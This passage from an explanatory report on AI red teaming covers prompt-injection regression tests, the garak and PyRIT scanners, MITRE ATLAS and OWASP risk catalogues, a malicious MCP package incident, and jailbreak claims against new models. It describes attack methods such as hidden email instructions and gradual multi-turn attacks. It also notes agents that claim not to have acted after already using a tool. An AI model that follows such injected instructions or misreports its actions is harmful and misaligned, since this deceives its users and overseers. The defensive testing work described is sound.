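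Better support comes from an experiment by Nasr and colleagues with MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check. An automated search with no information about how MELON worked beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the search a full description of the defence. Here people explained the target and the program searched for attacks. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or a general suggestion about strategy, so a tester could give it one idea and get many attacks.

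People also have to check the results an automated attacker reports. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated attacker raised its score by repeating a piece of text, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

Developers' spending suggests that they still want both human and automated attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, includes results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. It also describes Gray Swan's human competition on prompt injection, which ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection was helping to pay for a three-week bounty in which people attacked agents in software that real customers use.

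### How a person's discovery becomes an automated test

A regression test replays old attacks on a new version of a system. Once developers turn a red teamer's attack into a regression test, they don't have to pay that person to repeat it.

In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions that make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

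If a person finds an attack that does this, the developer first saves everything needed to repeat it, including the user's request, the other emails, the attack text, and the model's version and settings. Engineers then run the attack several times to see how often it works.

Next, they need an automatic way to recognise failure. In this scenario, a program can check whether the assistant marked that email as read. It's harder to check whether the summary hid what had happened, so Dziemian and colleagues had an AI judge score the reply from 0 to 10. Most of their scenarios used both checks.

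The developer then fixes the weakness, confirms that the attack no longer works and adds it to the tests run before every release. It makes sense to include reworded versions of the attack, since the model may have learned to recognise only the original text. Including a harmless version as well shows whether the fix has broken a useful feature, such as marking emails as read.

Dziemian and colleagues did this on a large scale, selecting 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They published the testing software but kept most of the attacks private, and offer to run the full set for researchers who ask.

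OpenAI reran human attacks from that competition on GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. The automatic grader reported one success, but a person checked it and found a grading error. New attacks may still succeed. Most of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study had also done well against old attacks, but did poorly against new ones written specifically for them.

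## What do garak and PyRIT do?

garak and PyRIT are free, open-source tools that help a team rerun known attacks before every release without writing all the software itself. garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a scanner that runs a large collection of ready-made tests on a system and reports which ones the system failed. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a framework that gives testers parts for building their own exercises. Like other automated methods, both tools send attacks, collect the replies and judge them.

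### How garak scans a system

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that they built the tool because researchers who publish an attack often release code that works only in their own experiment, so a security team that wanted to try several attacks had to adapt several programs. They modelled garak on Nmap, which finds the computers and services on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies, but garak sends prompts to a language model instead. Version 0.18.0, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

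A probe is a set of prompts, sometimes thousands, that tests for one kind of weakness, such as leaking training data or making false claims. In garak, a "generator" is the connection to the system being tested. That system can be a bare model or a whole application with filters and tools, so the choice of generator determines which safeguards the scan tests. Derczynski and colleagues, for example, couldn't get full results for models from the AI company Cohere because its service rejected their prompts as too toxic.

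A detector then checks each answer for one kind of failure. Some detectors search for keywords, while others are classifiers. Probes often produce tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to check by hand, as garak's *Understanding detectors* points out. Users can also add "buffs", which paraphrase, translate or otherwise change the prompts before garak sends them.

### One scan with a harmless probe

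One of garak's probes checks whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry. If a model often invents the same package name, a criminal could publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to follow the model's advice.

Suppose a company wants to test its coding assistant with this probe, and the probe contains 100 ordinary programming requests (the real number may differ). The user names the assistant and the probe on the command line. garak selects the probe's recommended detector and sends each request five times by default, collecting 500 answers.

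The detector picks out the package names in each answer and looks them up in the register. In 40 answers, it finds a name that isn't listed. garak then reports that 460 of 500 answers passed, a failure rate of 8%, and marks the result "FAIL". A single bad answer would also have produced a "FAIL", so the failure rate is more informative than the mark.

The 40 failures could come from eight requests that failed all five times or from 40 requests that failed once each. The first pattern would suggest that the assistant has trouble with a few subjects, and the second that it invents names more widely. The company can check this in garak's detailed report, which records every prompt, answer and verdict, or in a shorter "hit log" of only the failures.

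The company should also check some of the verdicts. If the assistant correctly recommends one of the company's private packages, the detector will raise a false alarm because the name isn't on the public register. It will also pass an invented name that a criminal has already registered, even though this is the case that would harm a programmer.

garak also produces a summary page, which can group the results under published categories such as the OWASP Top 10. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings give different top-level results, so two summaries of the same scan can make different problems look most serious.

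### Probes that adapt

Many of garak's probes work through a fixed list, but some respond to the target. The 2024 paper describes one that uses GPT-2, a small and already old model, as the attacker, trained on conversations in which people had gotten harmful replies from a chatbot. It got toxic replies from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta. garak can retrain this attacker on the successful attacks in its hit logs.

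Later versions of garak have added stronger adaptive probes, including Tree of Attacks with Pruning and one aimed at agents. Fixed prompts still make up much of its collection, but older descriptions of garak as a tool that only replays them are out of date.

### How PyRIT builds an exercise

PyRIT stands for Python Risk Identification Tool. Microsoft made it public in 2024, after finding that Counterfit, its 2021 tool for traditional machine learning systems, didn't suit generative AI (Microsoft, 2024). According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT let Microsoft's red team move from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

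PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, and the current version is 1.2.1. Some names have changed. For example, the parts that older guides call "orchestrators" are now "attacks". Version 1.0.0 also added some techniques from garak, so the two tools overlap more than they used to.

Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks because testers can combine them in many ways. Testers could use them, for instance, to check whether a persistent guest can talk a hotel's chat assistant into promising a free room upgrade after the hotel has told it never to do so.

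The testers start with a dataset of 20 goals, each based on an imaginary guest with a different reason for wanting an upgrade. The target is a test copy of the hotel's assistant. The testers then choose an attack, the component that runs the conversation and connects the other parts. They pick Crescendo, a gradual attack, and a second language model to write the guest's messages.

Many of the hotel's guests speak Spanish, so the testers add a converter that translates each message. Other converters can rephrase a prompt, put it on a picture or turn it into a Word document, and testers can use several in a row. Finally, they need a scorer to judge the replies, so they use an AI judge with the true-or-false question "Has the assistant promised a free upgrade?" They have to make sure this judge works in Spanish.

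In the first conversation, the attacking model generates a question about what kinds of room the hotel has. The converter translates it, the assistant answers and the scorer returns "false". The attacking model then uses the answer to generate its next message. This continues until the assistant promises an upgrade or the conversation reaches the testers' limit of ten messages.

Suppose the assistant complies in six of the 20 conversations, after five messages each time. The per-goal rate is 30%, but the rate per message is only 3.5%, because the 20 conversations took a total of 170 messages.

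PyRIT's memory saves every message and score in a database. After the hotel changes its assistant's instructions, the testers can run the same 20 goals again and compare the new conversations with the saved ones. They can also replace one part of PyRIT and keep the rest, for example by switching to a scorer that rates replies on a scale.

A target can be something other than a language model. To test for prompt injection, testers can make a storage folder the first target and plant a document in it, then make the second target an assistant that reads the folder. A scan limited to the assistant's chat window would not cover this route.

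Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a ready-made command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for attacking a system by hand. The scanner can run prepared scenarios on subjects such as data leaks and psychological harm.

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is a hosted service based on PyRIT. It is available through Foundry, the platform where Microsoft sells access to AI models and development tools. The first preview, announced in April 2025, ran automated scans for harmful content (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft later extended the service to agents, also as a public preview. The service reports its results as an attack success rate.

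### Which tool suits which job?

garak suits a team that wants a broad check for known weaknesses. PyRIT is more useful when the team has a particular failure in mind and needs an exercise designed around it.

| | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Scan for many known weaknesses | Build an exercise around chosen goals |
| Skill needed | Command line, and enough knowledge to check the verdicts | Little for a prepared scan; Python and red-teaming experience for a custom exercise |
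| Conversations | Mostly prepared prompts, with some adaptive probes | Single prompts or conversations of many turns |
| Agents | Connects to applications and has a probe for agents | Connects to applications, but testers may need extra software to see an agent's actions |
| Main choices left to the user | Probes, detectors and pass mark | Goals, attack, converters, attacking model and scorer |

*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that PyRIT runs and records long conversations well but is hard for beginners to use. Users also have to find a suitable attacking model, since many models refuse to write attacks, and the quality of the attacks varies with the model.

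The evaluation's main criticism is that PyRIT could send an agent a malicious request and score its written reply, but could not by itself observe which tools the agent had used or what had changed in its memory. An agent might write that it won't make a payment after it has already made one. Some models in Arena's test similarly used a tool before refusing. To catch such failures, testers have to connect PyRIT to the agent's activity records or to a simulated environment.

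The Cloud Security Alliance published its evaluation in June 2026, before the release of PyRIT 1.0.0, and some of its other criticisms no longer apply. For example, it found that PyRIT had built-in connections mainly to OpenAI and Microsoft services. The current version also connects to Anthropic, Google, Amazon and many others, and can operate a web application through a browser.

With either tool, the owner of the system must decide what counts as a failure. Derczynski and colleagues argue that undesirable output is a security problem only if it breaks a policy somebody has set. A swear word may be a failure in a homework helper for children but not in a program for writing film dialogue, and garak's toxic language detector can't identify which of these products it is testing. Anyone running the test also needs permission, since thousands of hostile prompts can disrupt a working service.

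### Do scanners agree with each other?

The most detailed independent comparison is from 2024, so its figures describe old versions. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak and PyRIT with Giskard, a scanner from a company of the same name, and CyberSecEval, Meta's set of tests for insecure code and other risks. The researchers, who worked at Fujitsu, ran all four on the same four models. These are the success rates that each tool reported for its jailbreaks:

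| Model | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |

A company testing Command R would have concluded that jailbreaks usually worked if it used garak, but rarely worked if it used PyRIT. PyRIT had the most success against Mistral Small, while the other three tools had the most success against Command R.

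Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the attacks. garak sent 802 jailbreak prompts, and PyRIT sent a different set of 310. Brokman and colleagues put the margin of error for garak's verdicts on Command R at about 17 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 65 points. Success rates from different scanners therefore can't be compared, even when both tools label their attacks "jailbreaks".

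A newer study, *GreyZone* (2026), tested PyRIT 1.1.0 and three other automated tools on 46 scenarios in ten agent applications. Each tool ran three times on every scenario, and only verified violations of the application's security policy counted as successes. PyRIT and Promptfoo, another open-source tool, each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%).

PyRIT can find real failures in agents, despite the limits that the Cloud Security Alliance described. But it found nothing in about three quarters of runs, so a developer who ran it once on one of these applications could easily have missed a weakness. PyRIT and Promptfoo had equal totals but may have broken different scenarios, so a team might learn more by using both.

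### How often are the detectors wrong?

Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand to check the tools' verdicts. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. The AI judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable overall than the fixed rules that garak and CyberSecEval mostly used. However, the paper's figures for PyRIT are hard to interpret. They include a 0.01% margin of error for a set of 310 prompts, where one wrong verdict would be an error of 0.3%.

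The mistakes the researchers describe are often simple. A garak detector missed an answer in which the model had taken on a forbidden role, because the answer lacked a colon that the detector searches for. A Giskard detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to produce unethical content. AI judges made different mistakes. One identified harmful information in an answer but counted the attack as a failure because another part of the answer contained a refusal.

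*When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that 82% of the built-in evaluators in garak 0.13.2 still used fixed rules, such as matching particular words. The study compared garak's verdicts with those of an AI judge, Grok 4.1, across 25 categories of attack, and flagged a category as unreliable if the two disagreed about more than 5% of answers. Disagreement doesn't show which judge was wrong, so the study used another judge to check.

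garak's developers now grade some of their detectors on answers whose correct labels they know. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The two are combined into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 160 real failures, and a detector flags 100 answers, of which 80 are real failures. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 score is about 0.62. garak grades scores above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "good", so this detector would earn that grade despite missing half of the failures. Anyone relying on a clean scan should therefore check the detector's recall as well as its grade. Some detectors have no grade because nobody has tested them this way.

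### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

A scan covers only the attacks in the tool's collection. Derczynski and colleagues stress that nobody can list every weakness of even a single model, and that keyword detectors flag only the problems their developers anticipated. A scan may therefore miss a new attack because the probes don't include it, or because the detector doesn't flag a similar prompt that succeeds.

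Both tools are public, as are many of the attacks and conversations they draw on, so a model may have learned to refuse those examples without becoming much harder to break. Derczynski and colleagues saw this problem in their own adaptive probe, which was trained on conversations that AI developers had already used to make models safer. Fixed tests can also miss a serious weakness, as they did with MetaSecAlign, which nearly always failed once the attacker adapted to it.

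A scan can also miss known weaknesses by chance. With garak's default of five attempts, a prompt that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing every time. If the detector catches only half of the successes, the chance of a clean result rises to 77%. Users can increase the number of attempts, but this makes the scan slower and more expensive, and it doesn't add new kinds of attack.

Derczynski and colleagues intended garak to help people explore a system and decide what to investigate. They consider it pointless to use the tool's results as a benchmark, because users choose different probes and settings for different products. Microsoft also uses automation to find risky areas that need more attention from its red team.

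A scan is more informative when it is repeated with the same settings after each change, as a regression test. Even an upgrade to a more capable model can introduce new failures. In an example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded prompt injections than an older GPT-3 model, probably because it was better at decoding them.

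## What are MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for?

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 are catalogues of what can go wrong with AI systems. Unlike garak and PyRIT, they don't run tests. Red teams use them to decide what to test and to describe their findings in terms others will recognise. ATLAS breaks attacks down into steps, and the OWASP Top 10 ranks the main risks in applications built on language models.

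### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS has the same structure as MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence against particular techniques. A case study breaks one attack into steps and labels each step with a tactic and a technique.

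The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS lists 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI: getting access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, in some case studies attackers make an agent use its tools in order to run commands, and in others they do it to gain higher-level permissions.

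ATLAS began in 2020 as a threat matrix for machine learning. MITRE built it with Microsoft and other companies, according to a guide from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In August 2026 EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counted 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The case study count was already out of date, because the numbering in MITRE's July release implies 68.

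Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, a security company. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send out stolen data. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a collaboration with banks, technology companies and others. The latest phase of that collaboration ended in April 2026.

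MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, but it adds some attacks much sooner than others. In early February 2026 it added four case studies on OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, three to 12 days after researchers demonstrated the attacks. It didn't add a September 2025 email theft until the end of March 2026.

Each technique also has a rating for the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

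MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 38 newest, 27 are exercises and 11 are incidents, so the number of case studies is not a count of criminal attacks. Some incidents did no known damage. For example, in July 2025 someone slipped instructions to delete users' files into an Amazon coding assistant, but Amazon said a syntax error prevented the instructions from running.

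### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security problems in software. It first published a list for applications built on large language models in 2023 and later produced a 2025 edition. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. These are its ten risks:

| 2026 rank | Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 rank |
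|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | An input makes the model behave in a way its developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or piece of software from outside is faulty or malicious | 3 |
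| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with a model or the data used to train it | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | An attacker runs up huge costs or overloads the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a wrong but believable answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other material meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database from which the model retrieves documents is insecure | 8 |
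| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises OWASP's definition of prompt injection, which includes instructions that users type themselves. A jailbreak therefore normally counts as prompt injection in OWASP's list, whereas ATLAS has a separate technique for jailbreaks.

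The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added categories for leaked system prompts and for vector databases, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but changed the order of eight and widened some of the ten. "System prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure" because a model's input may also contain retrieved documents and descriptions of its tools. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of this material, and so never to rely on its secrecy.

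### How OWASP ranks the risks

Earlier editions of the OWASP list depended on the judgement of security practitioners. For 2026, OWASP compared their votes with records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

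This weighting makes it hard for the incident data to outweigh a strong vote. Suppose each risk received two scores from 0 to 10, one from the practitioners' vote and one from the incident data (OWASP's actual calculation may differ). A risk that scored 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents would get 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1, or 7.75, while one that scored 3 in the vote and 9 on incidents would get 4.5.

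Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Misinformation ended up seventh. Invicti thinks that is probably still too low, because agents increasingly act on a model's answers without a person checking them.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to companies working hard to prevent them, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used prompt injection or if victims rarely noticed it. Similarly, MITRE's ATLAS summaries describe prompt injection in about two thirds of the 27 recent exercises, but clearly in only one of the 11 incidents. That incident was a malware prototype containing instructions meant to fool AI malware detectors,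 but the instructions didn't work on the models that researchers tried.

Hidden instructions often succeeded in Gray Swan's competition, which is a better reason to keep prompt injection near the top of the list. The weakness is clearly real, though nobody knows how often criminals exploit it.

The incident counts are also imperfect, because a vulnerability database records reported flaws whether or not an attacker has used them. One public database lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email that nobody had to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals exploited it. A category can therefore have many records because researchers study it a lot.

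### OWASP's list for agents and its red-teaming guides

In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from over 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. The older list treats a model as one component of an application, while the agent list covers systems in which the model acts by itself, uses tools, has a memory and affects other systems. The two overlap, and the 2026 edition of the older list refers readers to the agent list for parts of excessive agency and unbounded consumption.

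The agent list begins with goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. It also covers poisoned memories and failures that spread from one agent to another. In Penha's summary, the ninth risk is that an agent persuades a person to approve something dangerous, and the tenth is "rogue agents", which act outside their limits. An agent can develop such unsafe behaviour without an attacker. According to the security company Aikido, OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much independence as its task requires.

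Neither Top 10 explains how to run a red-team exercise. OWASP publishes separate guides for that, which OWASP Hub's *OWASP GenAI Security* lists among the project's resources. The project also has an initiative on AI red teaming and evaluation.

### One incident in both catalogues

The email theft that MITRE added in March 2026 involved Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. An MCP server is software that lets an AI agent use an outside service such as Postmark. An unknown attacker published an MCP server for Postmark on npm, a public registry of software packages, under the name "postmark-mcp", which Postmark had not registered.

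The first versions worked properly, and the package reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. The attacker then released a version that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker's own address. MITRE divides the attack into nine steps:

| Step | What happened | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker posed as Postmark and published a working package | Defense Evasion |
| 2 | The attacker altered the package to copy emails | Resource Development |
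| 3 | The attacker published the altered version | Resource Development |
| 4 | By waiting until people trusted the package, the attacker avoided the checks that new tools get | Defense Evasion |
| 5 | Organisations installed the update | Initial Access |
| 6 | The altered tool stayed connected to their agents | Persistence |
| 7 | Users told their agents to send email, which ran the malicious code | Execution |
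| 8 | The attacker received copies of the emails | Exfiltration |
| 9 | The emails could reveal private information and lists of clients | Impact |

In OWASP's 2026 list, this attack fits best under supply chain, because the victims installed a malicious component. Sensitive information disclosure describes the result. Prompt injection doesn't apply, since nobody tricked the model. The agents sent the emails their users had asked for, and the tool copied them. A red team that only tried to jailbreak the model would not have found the problem.

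The ATLAS version shows where a company could have stopped the attack. The company could have checked who published the package, reviewed the update before installing it, or compared the recipients a user requested with the addresses that received the message. A tester can build an exercise around any of these points. OWASP's category is quicker to apply and easier to explain to a manager, but it leaves out the order of events and how the attacker's patience made the update look trustworthy.

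Classifying an attack also takes judgement. MITRE defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but in the first step the attacker fooled people. Under OWASP's list, one analyst might record the incident as a supply chain problem and another as information disclosure, so their totals for the two categories would differ.

Neither classification shows how much harm the attack did. MITRE doesn't say how many organisations lost emails. The package's weekly download count is a poor substitute, because one company may download a package many times and some people never use what they download.

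### Planning tests and reporting findings

Security teams use the OWASP lists to test AI systems, choose defences and document risks for auditors and company boards, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. According to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, red teams use ATLAS to study how a technique works, defenders use it to decide what to detect first, and analysts use it to follow changes in criminals' methods.

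Suppose a public library has an assistant that searches the catalogue, reads documents that visitors upload and emails reminders. Its red team could start with OWASP's list and turn each risk into a question about this product. Will the assistant follow instructions in an uploaded document? Does it need to be able to email anyone except the cardholder? Can one visitor run up a large bill? The team could then use ATLAS to work out the steps of the most worrying attacks, and mark the techniques it has covered in MITRE's Navigator, a web application for annotating ATLAS.

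A "Realized" rating means there is evidence that a technique has been used in real attacks. It doesn't measure how likely or damaging an attack on this library would be. If time is limited, the team might start with techniques rated "Realized", but a technique that has so far worked only in a laboratory may also work very well against the library's assistant.

MITRE is also developing software, separate from ATLAS itself, to help teams carry out some of the attacks in the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate attackers, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. They also describe plans to connect the scripts to Caldera, MITRE's tool for running attack exercises.

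Catalogue codes let readers match findings in reports from different teams. If two contractors both label a finding "supply chain", the company can see that the problems are related even if the contractors describe them differently. OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and gives each framework's version.

Versions matter because OWASP's codes can change meaning between editions. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and means misinformation in the 2026 edition, so a company that compared its LLM07 findings across the two would be comparing unrelated problems. A finding also needs a description of the attack and a severity rating in addition to its code. Hidden context exposure, for example, can be harmless or help an attacker take over a system.

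### Why covering every category isn't enough

A team can test every category and still miss serious weaknesses, because each category contains many possible attacks. If the library's testers try one prompt injection 20 times and it always fails, they can mark prompt injection as tested, but a different injection might work every time. A useful coverage report therefore lists the attacks tried, the number of attempts and the system version for each category.

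Security teams have had this problem with ATT&CK too. Sundar (2026), who leads research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, links to a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of techniques hid gaps in how defences were implemented.

The catalogues also leave out some of what red teams look for. ATLAS covers attacks, so it excludes a model that invents a fact on its own, though OWASP's misinformation category includes this. Microsoft's red team has tested for bias in generated pictures and examined a chatbot's replies to a grieving user, but none of OWASP's ten categories is about either. A team that planned its tests only from the two catalogues would probably skip both.

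In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Wilson advises assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and limiting what it can access, decide and do. A red team can test those limits by assuming that an attacker already controls the library's assistant, then checking whether the assistant can email a stranger or read another visitor's documents.

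## How soon after release are new models broken?

Somebody usually claims to have broken a major new model within hours or days of its release. This already happened with ChatGPT in 2022, so the time between release and the first claimed break has had little room to shrink since. The claimed breaks range from getting a few offensive sentences out of a model to getting it to comply with nearly every dangerous request the attackers tried.

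The table gives an early public claim for each model, though not always the first, since people can break a model without telling anyone. "None known" means there seems to have been no public reply or claim.

| Model | Released | Public claim | Who made it | What they reported | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Same day | Many users | Answers to forbidden requests | OpenAI had warned that this could happen |
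| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Within hours, according to a later report | Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI | Homophobic statements, phishing emails, support for violence | OpenAI had said that jailbreaks still existed |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Same day | Pliny, an anonymous jailbreaker | Drug recipes and alleged weapon plans | None known |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | All 50 common jailbreak prompts worked | None known |
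| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Two days later | NeuralTrust | Instructions for a petrol bomb | None known |
| GPT-OSS | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | Pliny | Answers about drugs, weapons and malware | None known |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX | Instructions for explosive devices | General reply, neither accepting nor disputing the claims |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Almost immediately | Promptfoo | One automated attack succeeded 78.5% of the time | OpenAI's own tests had also found a decline |
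| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 24 April 2026 | 11 May 2026 | FAR.AI | Three attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Pliny | Screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects | Anthropic disputed the claim |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None known | | | |

### From ChatGPT to GPT-5.2

Two days after ChatGPT came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022), a collection of examples of users getting past the model's refusals. OpenAI had warned at launch that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and WIRED reported the next month that Polyakov, who ran a security company, had needed only a couple of hours to break it. OpenAI's launch announcement had again acknowledged that jailbreaks existed, so in a sense GPT-4 was already broken when it was released.

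The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. According to apurvns.pages.dev, a personal website that cites a news report, OpenAI launched the model at 10:30 and Pliny had broken it by 14:29, about four hours later if both times are in the same time zone.

A day after OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models, Pliny claimed that the models would answer forbidden questions. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI had already trained the larger model for biological and cyber misuse as a test, and had concluded that it stayed below the company's high-risk threshold. The two results are compatible because Pliny's claim was about whether the models would answer, while OpenAI had tested how dangerous the answers could become.

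OpenAI and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. At least three groups still said they had broken it within a day of its release. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, reported needing three messages, and Tenable, another security company, reported needing four. Both led the model towards the subject gradually. NeuralTrust's researchers had also made the Grok 4 claim a month earlier, according to a SecurityWeek report quoted in Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise* (2025).

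The contrast between 5,000 hours and one day is not so surprising, because many people can try at once. If 5,000 people each tried for one hour on release day, they would spend as much time as all the earlier testers combined, and only one of them would have to succeed.

The third group, SPLX, sells AI security testing and ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. GPT-5 scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety with no safety instructions in its system prompt, and 43.4% and 57.1% with basic instructions. SPLX called the raw model "nearly unusable" for businesses. Businesses normally add their own instructions, so the higher scores are more relevant to most products, though they are still poor.

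Promptfoo, whose testing tool did as well as PyRIT in the *GreyZone* study, tested GPT-5.2 in about 30 minutes, according to Plushcap's summary of the company's post, *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. A newer model can be easier to break than the one it replaces. The post cites OpenAI's own jailbreak benchmark, on which GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 and its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.976. If these scores were simple pass rates, the failure rate would have risen about fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%.

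### Does a petrol bomb recipe prove anything?

People who claim to have broken a model often ask it for instructions for making a petrol bomb. Slashdot readers argued about what this proves. One pointed out that the same instructions are in a hundred places on the internet, so a model that repeats them adds almost no danger.

Others replied that the recipe is only a test, like the EICAR file, a harmless file that people use to check whether antivirus software works. If the software misses the file, it may miss a real virus too. Another reader thought a petrol bomb was a sensible choice because trying to get help with a pathogen would be much riskier for the testers.

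The comparison with antivirus software works if the same safeguard protects against both subjects. Trained refusals cover both petrol bombs and pathogens, so a failure on one is some evidence of weakness on the other. But developers also build classifiers for particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and an attacker who gets a petrol bomb recipe may never have encountered those classifiers. The GPT-5 claims are therefore good evidence that its refusals were unreliable, but weak evidence about its protection against the worst misuse.

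### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The argument over Fable 5 centred on the same distinction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released the model with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made these safeguards cautious, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

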